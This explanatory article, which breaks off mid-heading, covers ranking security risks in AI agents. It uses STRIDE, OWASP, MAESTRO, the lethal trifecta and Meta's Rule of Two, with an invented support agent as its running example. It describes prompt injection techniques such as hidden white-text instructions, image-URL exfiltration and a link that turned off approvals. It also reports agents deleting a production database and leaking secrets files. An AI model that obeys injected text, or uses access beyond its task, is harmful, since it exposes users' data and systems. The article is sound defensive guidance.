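# Prioritising security risks in AI agent frameworks: narrow exposures and systemic vulnerabilities

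## What is being compared when engineers rank an agent's risks?

Risk prioritisation means deciding which known weaknesses to repair first when a security team has found more than it can repair at once. Engineers have done this for ordinary software for decades, but AI agents make it harder. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and carries them out through tools. The damage a weakness can do depends heavily on which tools and data the owner has connected.

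Engineers often have to rank a large exposure that has no safeguard against a minor harm that an existing safeguard already reduces and a little more work would reduce further. Putting the large exposure first is often sensible, but people who argue about the order can mean different things by "risk", "severity" and "systemic", so they need to agree on definitions before they compare numbers.

### How an agent works

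The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working description close to the one above: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. For example, a hypothetical company has a support agent that answers customer email. The agent reads incoming messages and their attachments, can read every customer record, and can send email to any address.

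A customer writes to ask where an order is. The agent's software joins the message to a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions for the model, and a list of tools the model may use. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and produces more text, including a request in a fixed format to find the record for the customer's email address. The software carries out the request, appends the record to the text and runs the model again. After a few rounds, the model produces a reply and a request to send it.

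The surrounding software, rather than the model, accesses the database and the mail server. It uses credentials (a password or an access key) that belong to the agent, not to the customer who wrote in. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, classes such accounts as non-human identities and warns that they may lack the session-based oversight of an ordinary user login. Many agents also have a memory, either a record of the current session or a long-term store that later sessions draw on. False information that enters the long-term store can keep influencing the agent after the message that carried it is gone.

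Developers increasingly take this loop ready-made from an agent framework, a software library or platform that connects the model to its tools, memory and other agents. Popular frameworks include LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI. Agents also commonly use protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which standardises how an agent connects to a tool. A deployment is one organisation's running installation of an agent, with its own data, permissions and settings. Two deployments can run identical framework code but expose completely different things to an attacker.

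### How an attacker borrows the agent's permissions

In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to the single stretch of input the model reads, so that the model treats the added text as an instruction. The attacker can type it in directly or, in the indirect form, leave it in an email, web page or document that the agent will read later.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of the input is data, so the database engine never runs that part as a command. A language model has no such division between data and commands. It predicts the next token, a fragment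 of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that no defence will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

Suppose a stranger asks the support agent about delivery times and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to send customer records to an outside address. If the model follows it, the software looks up the records with valid credentials and the mail server sends them from an authorized account. Every access check passes without a stolen password, because the agent is permitted to take each of these actions.

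Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a component with high privileges that carries out a request for somebody with low ones. Limiting each tool may not help, since OWASP points out that an agent can chain tools in ways their designers did not expect, and two steps that are harmless alone can together leak data. David C advises developers to judge the impact of an injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct control of the agent's tools. He also passes on a design rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The support agent breaks this rule whenever it opens a stranger's email while it has access to every customer record.

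Developers train models to prioritise the company's instructions, or they mark outside text as data. Both methods can lower an attacker's success rate, but not to zero. CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, instead converts the user's request into code in a restricted language. As the code runs, an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security policies. This limits the effects of confusing the model but doesn't make the model harder to confuse.

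### Threats, vulnerabilities and risks

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contains most of the standard vocabulary. Its *Cyber Threat* entry defines a *threat*, in short, as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system. For the support agent, one threat is a criminal who sends email with hidden instructions. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. The company can repair only what a threat would exploit, not the threat itself.

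NIST's *vulnerability* entry describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation. In the support agent, the weakness is that a stranger's text can trigger a mail tool that accepts any recipient. This counts as a vulnerability even if the code has no bugs. The *Vulnerability* page from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists configuration and design decisions as causes alongside software defects. This matters for agents because a team that looks only for bugs would miss the mail tool, which works as designed.

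A *control* is any measure that makes an attack less likely or less damaging. Some controls are probabilistic, like a filter that catches most passages of the system prompt in the agent's replies. Others are deterministic, like a list of approved recipients that the mail software enforces regardless of what text the model produces. The Frontier Model Forum recommends both kinds and warns against relying on detection alone.

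*Severity* is how bad a flaw would be if somebody exploited it, leaving aside how likely that is in a given deployment. It is usually scored from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." NVD publishes only base scores, which reflect a flaw's innate characteristics, and leaves each organisation to make any adjustments for itself. A flaw in a widely used mail tool would therefore have the same published base score for the support agent, which can read every customer record, and for an agent that can read only the shop's opening hours.

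Most definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *risk* treat it as a function of the harm an event would do and the chance that it occurs. The support agent's mail weakness is therefore a high risk only if the records are valuable and someone is reasonably likely to try to get them and succeed. Usage varies, even within that glossary. NIST report 7435 defines "threat" as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event, and "risk" as the relative impact that an exploited flaw would have in a user's environment, which is closer to what others call severity. Two engineers may therefore disagree over a ranking only because they learned the terms from different documents.

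NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after controls are applied. If a filter stops nine in ten attempts to extract the system prompt, the risk from the tenth is residual. David C treats all prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes and that organisations have to manage through design and operation. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor use for a language model.

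A list of security findings shows vulnerabilities, often with their severities, but a team needs to compare the available repairs by how much risk each would remove relative to the work it takes.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

Engineers use "systemic" for two largely unrelated properties, one of which is reach within a single deployment. A narrow exposure is a weakness whose worst direct result is small and confined to one function or kind of data, while a broad exposure lets an attacker reach much of what the deployment can read or change. The extent of this reach is called the blast radius. It covers everything an attacker could read, change or trigger after taking over one component, and it depends largely on permissions. An injection that does limited harm to a tightly confined agent could, in the Frontier Model Forum's example, lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes in an agent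 with broad access to files and stored credentials.

The other property is inheritance. A shared flaw is a weakness in a framework, protocol or default setting that many deployments inherit when they adopt it. "Systemic vulnerability" covers both broad exposures and shared flaws, so it helps to specify which one is meant.

A flaw can have one property without the other. Suppose a framework, by default, reveals its version number to anyone who sends the agent a malformed message. Ten thousand deployments might inherit the flaw, but each would reveal only a version number. The support agent's exposure, by contrast, is broad, but it comes from the company's own decision to let the agent access every record and email any address. Another deployment on the same framework that restricted its recipients would face far less risk.

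Part of the support agent's weakness is inherited, which counts against this classification, because every agent that runs on a current language model shares the model's failure to separate instructions from data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, and traced all four to this flaw. But the company's own permissions, not the shared flaw, determine how much an attacker gains through the support agent.

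The two properties varied separately in a real case. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the security firm Check Point Research found a channel between ChatGPT accounts that should have had no contact. OpenAI ran each account's code in an isolated container, but all the containers could reach one internal service for software packages, and any container could read notes that another left there. An attacker could leave instructions in the notes, then use a prompt or a shared conversation to send the victim's agent to look for them. The flaw was in a service that many accounts used, but the harm depended on the account. The attacker got at least the contents of the chat, and the researchers showed that the attacker could also get email if the victim had connected Gmail. OpenAI has since closed the path.

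### Two findings and one team

The invented company tests its support agent and finds two problems.

Finding A is that a user can make the agent reveal its system prompt. The prompt holds no secrets, and a filter already stops most attempts. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* supports a relaxed view of this, since developers should not treat the prompt as a secret and an attacker can work out many of its rules by using the application. The finding would be more serious if the prompt contained passwords, or if the company relied on its wording to control who may do what. The 2026 edition of the OWASP list renamed the category "hidden context exposure", which, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains, now covers any behind-the-scenes material that an attacker can read back. That would include a leak of customer records from the model's input, but finding A concerns only the system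 prompt.

In Finding B, instructions hidden in an email or attachment can make the agent send customer records to an outsider, and nothing prevents this. Real customer-service systems have had related weaknesses. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a researcher got chatbots to send phishing messages from companies' own addresses.

An attack route is a sequence of steps that leads from an attacker's entry point to a harm. Finding B has two attack routes, one starting in the text of an email and the other in an attachment. The company's estimates, all invented, are as follows.

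| | Finding A: system prompt revealed | Finding B: customer records sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Control in place | Filter that stops most attempts | None |
| Chance of success in a year | 0.6 | 0.30 by email text, 0.30 by attachment |
| Loss | $5,000 | $2,000,000 if either route succeeds |
| Proposed repair | Better filter | Restrict who can receive the agent's email |
| Work | 5 engineer-days | 10 engineer-days |

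The 0.6 chance for finding A already accounts for the current filter. The two routes in finding B succeed or fail independently, and the total loss is $2,000,000 whether one or both succeed.

On the face of it, the company should fix finding B first. Its expected loss, the probability of a harm in a year multiplied by the cost of that harm, is hundreds of times that of finding A, and fixing it takes twice the work. Several things could still change that order. The probabilities are guesses and might be badly wrong. The repair for B might achieve less than expected, since a support agent has to write to customers and an attacker can become a customer. The better filter might fit into a week when work on B cannot start. And the system prompt, though worth little in itself, might help an attacker word the email that gets the records out.

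## How does threat modelling find the threats to an agent?

The invented company found its two problems by testing its support agent, but testing finds only the attacks that somebody thinks to try. Threat modelling is a more systematic way to find threats, and a team can start it before writing any code. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did the team do a good job?

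Adam Shostack, a consultant who led the design of a threat-modelling tool at Microsoft, refined the wording of the questions between 2006 and 2014 and discourages people from rephrasing them. Asking what the team is "building" would invite it to reopen every finished decision instead of looking at the part it can still change easily. "What can go wrong?" avoids a debate about what counts as a threat, and people without security training can answer it. "What are we going to do about it?" allows the team to drop a feature, accept a risk or transfer it to somebody else, as well as add a control. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the exercise worked and whether it was worth the time.

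Shostack says teams that find risks late have fewer choices and often end up arguing about priority. Finding risks early helps, but the four questions don't include a rule for ranking them.

### Drawing the support agent

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises starting with assets, the things worth protecting, rather than with attacks. The support agent's obvious assets are the customer records, its credentials and its ability to send email in the company's name. Microsoft would add the integrity of the agent's instructions and actions, and customers' trust in its answers, which it thinks teams often under-protect. The team also writes down what the agent must never do, such as sending one customer's record to somebody else.

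The team then draws how data moves. Stellar's *How do we model threats?*, a guide for developers on the Stellar blockchain network, asks for a written description of the application and a data-flow diagram. Such a diagram shows the outside parties, the programs that process data, the places that store it and the flows between them. Shostack points out that a whiteboard sketch of another kind can do the same job. The support agent has five main flows:

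1. A stranger's email, with any attachment, reaches the agent's software.
2. The software joins the email to the system prompt and the list of tools, and sends all of it to the model.
3. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool.
4. The software looks up a record in the customer database, using the agent's credentials.
5. The software hands a message to the mail server, which delivers it to any address.

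Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between zones with different privileges. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) marks eight in a model of a healthcare assistant. It treats every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumes that flows that stay inside a boundary are secure.

The obvious boundaries on the support agent's diagram are at the two ends. A stranger's email comes in, perhaps with a forged sender or hidden instructions, and company data goes out through the mail server. If an outside provider hosts the model, flows 2 and 3 also cross a boundary, and the team should ask what data the provider keeps.

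The lookup in flow 4 can be unsafe even though the company runs both the software and the database. The model that requests it has just read the stranger's email, so the assumption about flows within a boundary does not hold. Microsoft recommends treating the step that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, and any point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. For the support agent, this shifts the team's attention to flow 2.

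This is in some tension with Shostack's advice that each team should concentrate on the part it is working on. He warns that analysts who take in ever larger systems produce findings that nobody in the room can act on. But Microsoft reports that AI systems tend to fail in the gaps between components, and Finding B is in one of those gaps. The mail team could examine its tool and the database team its queries, and both could conclude that everything works as designed. At least one threat modelling session for an agent therefore has to follow a single email through the whole system.

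### STRIDE on the support agent

To answer "What can go wrong?", many teams use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of its six categories. In the thorough version, the team checks every element of the diagram against each category. A few results for the support agent show how this works.

| Category | Meaning | Example on the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger forges a customer's address, and the software looks up that customer's record |
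| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An insider edits the stored system prompt |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Records leave from the agent's account, and no log shows which email prompted this |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The agent reveals its system prompt, or sends out customer records |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An email sends the agent into an endless series of tool requests |
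| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A stranger with no account gets the use of the agent's access to every record |

The table contains four problems that the company's testing missed. But STRIDE classifies threats by the kind of harm, not its size, so the table puts findings A and B in the same category, information disclosure, although one would cost the company $5,000 and the other $2,000,000.

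### Does STRIDE miss the threats peculiar to agents?

In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Huang (2025) argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover threats such as data poisoning and does not model autonomous behaviour well. OWASP is less critical, saying that practitioners must expand such methods or map them to AI vulnerabilities. One way to test Huang's stronger claim is to check whether two threats that people regard as specific to agents fit into STRIDE's categories.

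In goal hijacking, an attacker's text gives the agent a new objective, as the white text in the stranger's email does. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants false information that the agent stores and later relies on. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) classed the hijacking of an agent's reasoning or goals as tampering, and memory poisoning as both tampering and information disclosure. Their nine agent threats use all six STRIDE categories, so STRIDE appears able to represent them.

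Classifying goal hijacking as tampering has a drawback, though. An engineer who reads "tampering" will normally think of signatures and checksums, which show whether somebody altered a file or message. The stranger's email would pass those checks because it arrives exactly as the stranger wrote it. Elevation of privilege fits at least as well, since the stranger ends up using the agent's permissions, and it suggests the more useful fix of reducing those permissions.

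For memory poisoning, a data-flow diagram mostly leaves out how the attack develops over time. Suppose the company gave its agent a long-term memory store, and a customer planted a false refund rule there. OWASP describes a similar case in which other agents consult the same memory and repeat the mistake. The diagram would show one arrow into the store and one out, but not the weeks that might pass between them. It also would not show what Narajala and Narayan call a belief loop, where the agent records a conclusion based on the false rule and later cites its own record as evidence. Deleting the original rule would then leave the later entries in place. OWASP recommends taking snapshots of the memory so that a team can roll it back. A team that had only labelled the threat "tampering" might not think of this measure.

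STRIDE is least suited to harms that involve no attacker. OWASP's taxonomy includes agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways without malicious input, and Microsoft asks teams to consider users who rely too much on a wrong answer. If the support agent invented a refund rule by itself, none of the six categories would fit well.

Teams can still use STRIDE for agents, but they need to supplement it with examples. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack rejects the idea that STRIDE is "old and tired". Nagaraja and Bahsi used it for their healthcare assistant, but added attacks from OWASP's list for language-model applications and from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

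### What the agent-specific lists add

OWASP's agentic taxonomy lists 17 threats, from memory poisoning (T1) to supply-chain compromise (T17). It organises them by questions about the agent, such as whether it decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. A team uses the answers to identify which threats to consider. The support agent decides its own steps, so the company would consider goal manipulation. In one of OWASP's scenarios for this threat, the attacker adds small sub-goals over time, so that the agent drifts from its purpose while each step still looks reasonable.

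The taxonomy also covers attacks on the people who supervise agents. If the company required an employee to approve every outgoing email, an attacker could swamp that employee with requests until they approved a harmful one. This attack is much easier to think of from the taxonomy than from the words "denial of service", the category Narajala and Narayan put it in. But OWASP deliberately leaves out threats that are not specific to agents. Finding A belongs to its separate list for language-model applications, so a company using only the agentic taxonomy could overlook it.

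Huang's method, MAESTRO, divides an agent's surroundings into seven layers and asks what could go wrong in each. They are:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability (the tools that monitor the agent)
6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the others
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other applications

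The layers are useful mainly for finding threats in parts of the system that the support agent's diagram left out. The diagram doesn't show the framework's code, where a malicious library could affect every deployment that installs it. It also doesn't show a monitoring system. If the company logged every prompt to address the repudiation threat, the log would contain customer records and need its own protection. Huang's fifth layer covers this risk because it includes leaks through logs and dashboards.

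A single attack can cross several layers. In finding B, hidden text arrives as data, the model follows it, and the agent misuses its mail tool. A team that files threats by layer might list this attack three times, and should merge the entries before counting or ranking threats.

### Putting the threats in order

All of these methods list threats better than they rank them. OWASP numbers its threats only to label them, and its main table gives each one a description and some mitigations, but no likelihood or severity. Narajala and Narayan do rate their threats, but they give seven of the nine a likelihood of High or Very High, and eight an impact of Severe or Critical. "Very High" isn't on their likelihood scale, which stops at High. Their ratings are based on theory and a panel of seven experts rather than on attacks against running systems, and a rating for agents in general can't account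 for what a particular agent can reach.

Microsoft developed a score called DREAD for this purpose. It rates a threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and teams commonly average the five numbers. Microsoft's product teams had reportedly dropped it by about 2008 because engineers gave the same threat different ratings and argued over them, but the company's guidance for driver developers still described it in 2023.

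For example, suppose an engineer scores finding A, in the order above, 1, 8, 8, 1 and 8, and finding B 9, 4, 5, 10 and 4. The averages are 5.2 and 6.4, a small gap for two findings whose expected losses differ by a factor of hundreds. If a colleague thinks finding B is harder to discover and exploit, and scores it 9, 2, 3, 10 and 2, its average falls to 5.2, the same as finding A's. The low marks for discoverability are especially awkward because they make a flaw seem less serious when nobody has noticed it yet.

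MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology* uses words instead. Severity runs from Low to Critical and likelihood from Unlikely to Very Likely. A matrix combines them into a risk level, also from Low to Critical, which sets the deadline. The team must mitigate a Critical risk before deployment, a High one within one or two development sprints and a Medium one within the current quarter, and it leaves a Low one until the next review. If two threats tie, the team starts with the one that attackers can reach over the network, and then with the one that needs no special conditions.

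The guide then turns the levels into numbers from 1 to 4 and adjusts for existing controls:

effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

The status is 0 if there is no control, 0.5 if the control is incomplete and 1 if it is complete. Finding B is a large-scale data breach, so its severity is Critical. Its likelihood is Possible, which makes its risk level Critical, or 4, and it has no control, so its effective risk is also 4. Finding A has Low severity, and its rate of 0.6 a year counts as Likely, so its risk level is Medium, or 2. The existing filter is an incomplete control, so the effective risk is half that, or 1.

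That is the sensible order, but the formula counts the filter twice. The guide defines likelihood as the chance of exploitation "given current controls", so the 0.6 already reflects the filter, and the formula then discounts for it again. It does the same for any threat with a partial control, which pushes exposures without a control up the list, whether or not they deserve it. The guide does warn that the formula is only a starting point and that a team should also consider factors such as blast radius and the attacker's motivation. The matrix also has other faults common to risk matrices.

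Microsoft now advises setting priorities by impact alone, rather than by impact multiplied by likelihood. Likelihood is left out of the ranking because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. It should still shape the response, such as whether people or software handle the failures.

This is a good argument against careless use of probability, but not against multiplication. A team that multiplies the one-in-a-million chance by the number of interactions correctly finds that the event is common. An agent that answers a thousand emails a day would meet such an event about once every three years. Microsoft's rule would still rank finding B above finding A without an estimate of probability, which helps when such estimates are poor. But the rule doesn't help to rank two equally harmful findings when one is far more likely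 than the other.

### One recent assessment, from threats to repairs

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi took the process further than most studies do. They returned to their healthcare assistant, in which software called an orchestrator plans tasks and passes requests between a language model, patient records and outside tools. The assistant is a representative design rather than a running system, and they assumed that it had no controls yet. They grouped the threats from their STRIDE analysis under three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and making the system unavailable.

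For each goal, they drew an attack tree, a diagram of the ways to reach it. To score how easily an attacker could carry out each step, they used the CVSS ratings of similar published flaws. Where the attacker had a choice, they used the score of the easiest option, and where an attack needed several steps, they used the score of the hardest. They counted the harm only once, at the goal.

The result was 15 main attack paths, 13 of which scored 7.5 out of 10. Prompt injection scored the same as tampering with the model, and stealing a user's session scored the same as extracting patient data from the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that the scores matched because nearly all the paths started from the network and needed no special privileges or conditions, and because they had given every goal the same level of impact. They add that equal scores don't make the risks equivalent, and that the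 trees still show where each path could be broken. That is useful to a designer, but a team still can't tell from it which of the 13 paths to work on first.

The scores separate better once controls are included. For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, the study compares four sets of controls. An attacker must first reach the model's input, in one of five ways such as stealing a clinician's login, and then get the model to follow the injected text.

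| Repair | Score afterwards | Cost level of the controls (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Protect one of the five ways in | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean up and separate the prompt text | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting one way in achieves little because the attacker can use another. Once all five are protected, human approval adds nothing to the score, although the paper still makes a case for it as a last safeguard. Protecting all five takes six controls, including the one that protects a single way in, yet it appears to cost no more than that one control because the table gives the range of cost levels for the individual controls, not their total. A team therefore can't use the table to work out how much risk each repair removes for the money.

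The order of repairs would also be different for the support agent. Anyone with an email address can send text to its model, so there is no login to protect and the best-scoring repair would do little. Cleaning up the prompt text would still be worth considering. The scores would not reflect the benefit of letting the agent read fewer records, because the method holds the harm fixed when scoring a repair.

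In the companion paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi had ranked four outcomes of interference with medical procedures by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored 20, corrupted medication advice 16, unauthorised procedures 12 and a mix-up between patients' data 9. This order is much clearer, largely because they let the harm vary between outcomes. But the scores are two researchers' opinions of an assistant that exists only as a design, and they had not yet asked clinicians and security practitioners whether they agreed.

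## What do an agent's permissions reveal before anyone estimates a probability?

The healthcare ratings depended on opinions about how likely each attack was. A team can postpone estimating likelihood by assuming that an attacker has already deceived the model, then working out what the attacker could do with it. That depends mostly on the agent's permissions, which the company chose and can look up.

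David C gives the main argument for starting with permissions. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that limit what a deceived model can do. He is wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword those phrases. The harmful outcomes are much easier to list. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an injection that does real harm must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or cause untrusted content to trigger a capability outside the agent's own set.

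### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent three things at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection", argues that this kind of data theft works only if the attacker's instructions can reach the model, the model can access the data, and the data can travel back to the attacker. If the company removes any one of these, the theft fails even when the injection fools the model completely, so nobody has to estimate how often that happens. Willison has little faith in filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since a determined attacker will look for the ones that get through.

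Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers posted an issue, a kind of public bug report, in a public project on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent that read the issue followed the instructions in it, looked through the developer's private projects and published their names in a public proposal for a code change. A single GitHub connector supplied all three elements.

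The outgoing channel can be hard to notice. An agent that displays an image from the web can leak data, because the image's address can contain whatever the attacker told the model to put there.

### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, extends the idea to other harms. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

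- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state, for example by altering a database, or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three within a single session should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

Meta gives examples of each combination. A travel assistant that reads the web and holds a customer's details has to ask before it books or pays. A research assistant that can send requests to any website runs in a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent that can change production systems reads only material filtered by who wrote it. An agent may also switch combinations during a task, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

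### Both tests on the support agent

The support agent fails both tests. It reads email from strangers, can open every customer record and can send email to any address. To rank findings, the company should check which permissions each attack uses, because the tests only classify agents.

Finding B uses all three. Finding A needs only a stranger's message and a reply, and doesn't use the customer records or the agent's ability to email outsiders. This ranks finding B first without the estimates of 0.30 and 0.6, though somebody still has to judge that the records are sensitive and the prompt is not.

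Each way of passing the tests would limit what the agent can do for the company. If the agent read email only from known customers, it could not help new ones, and a customer could still attack it. If it had no access to records, it could not tell anyone where an order is. A milder restriction would let it open only the record that matches the sender's address. Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest element to cut without making an agent much less useful. The company's proposed repair for finding B does this by restricting who can receive the agent's email.

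But restricting recipients might not prevent leaks. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening an email could send data to an attacker in the image request. The support agent could leak records the same way by emailing a legitimate customer whose email program loaded the image. The fix would therefore also have to block outside images.

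Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool would not visit an address that the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already read. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links, which also made it less useful for ordinary browsing. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests, also gives up some usefulness for security. Dane Stuckey, the company's head of information security, said that users lose some functionality and that the mode isn't meant for everyone.

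These drawbacks would be harder to justify if prompt injections stopped working. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in one coding tool, though Willison wants more independent confirmation.

### Keeping all three and asking a person

The company could keep all three properties and have an employee approve each email, as Meta allows. That would use up much of the time the agent saves, and people tend to approve too readily. Willison cites an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

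Anthropic published this result to support its own automatic approval system, which it says would have blocked 89% of those commands. Developers who approve commands all day may also behave differently from support staff who read letters. But Meta's exception requires a reliable check, and the study suggests that asking someone to click "OK" is often unreliable.

An attacker may also be able to switch off the approvals. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a link, made by the security firm Zenity Labs, that created an agent under the victim's account. The agent could use the apps the victim had already connected, and the link's instructions set every permission to "Never ask". An approval step is much weaker if the software it restricts can change the setting.

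### Mapping the blast radius

The two tests give only yes-or-no answers. To find out how far an attacker could get, the team maps the blast radius, starting from credentials rather than tools. For each credential, it lists what an attacker could read or change with it and which other systems accept it. The team then repeats this for any credentials an attacker could find in those systems, until it finds no new ones.

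With some more invented details, the support agent's map might begin like this:

| Credential | What it can read | What it can change | Further systems it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database login | Every customer record | Nothing, because it is read-only | A reporting database that accepts the same login |
| Mailbox login | All mail in the support mailbox, old and new | It can delete mail, and send it in the company's name | Any service that sends password resets to the support address |
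| Key for the hosted model | Past requests, if the provider stores them | The company's bill | Other projects on the same account |

The mailbox login could also give an attacker access to the company's accounts on other websites. An attacker could request a password reset at a supplier's website, then have the agent read the resulting email and forward the link. The company would probably miss this risk if it considered only the mail tool, which just reads and sends messages.

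A credential's purpose is a poor guide to what it permits. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, with a single command. According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS had created the agent's token only to manage web domains, but its hosting company, Railway, gave every such token full access to its interface, including deletion. Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept backups in the same volume as the data. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, although Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the lost data from off-site copies.

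The map should also include credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant that needed one access token from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords and credentials for personnel and analytics systems. The assistant sent the whole file to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. When the file was missing from another copy of the project, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which contained more passwords. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor, but a team can easily check its own configuration files for the same problem.

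### How Meta's support assistant gave away accounts

In May 2026 attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for help. Meta had allowed the assistant to change an account's email address and reset its password. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attacker used a VPN to appear to be in the victim's region, began a password reset and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a confirmation code to the new address, followed by a link to reset the password. Two-factor authentication did not prevent this. The targets included Sephora and the Obama White House account, and two of the stolen usernames were reportedly worth over $1 million combined.

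The assistant had all three properties in the rule Meta had published seven months earlier. It took requests from strangers, had access to the account systems and could change them. If it had only been able to explain how to reset a password, the attackers would have gained very little from the same conversation. Meta's emergency fix disabled the assistant's functions for changing email addresses and resetting passwords.

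Meta told reporters there had been "no breach of our systems", according to TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password*. This may be true in the narrow sense that nobody had to break in. According to the German article *Meta-KI-Hack*, Check Point blamed the assistant's lack of a deterministic authentication check. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address. With that check, the assistant could have kept its powers, but customers who had lost access to their old email would have needed another way to prove their identity.

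### Damage without theft

An agent with no external communication can still delete or corrupt data. Willison concedes that the trifecta misses this, and in his 2025 series *Prompt injection* he welcomes the Rule of Two because it includes changes of state. But he objected that Meta's original diagram marked combining untrustworthy inputs with state changes as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters, not only those with private data. An agent without such access could change things freely only where the changes do no serious harm, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

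This answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what the company considers sensitive. If the support agent can save notes in a folder that seems unimportant, and another program uses those notes to issue refunds, then the folder is sensitive. Long-term memory causes a related problem, because starting a new session offers little protection if the agent loads an attacker's text from the previous one.

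OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to an agent that misinterpreted a routine task, not to an attacker. The Rule of Two allows an agent that reads only trusted material to access and change production systems, so an agent could satisfy the rule and still delete the database. Meta states that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers should also follow the principle of least privilege by giving each component only the access it needs. The blast-radius map is more useful here because it shows what the agent could delete, whatever the reason.

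### Agents that pass separately

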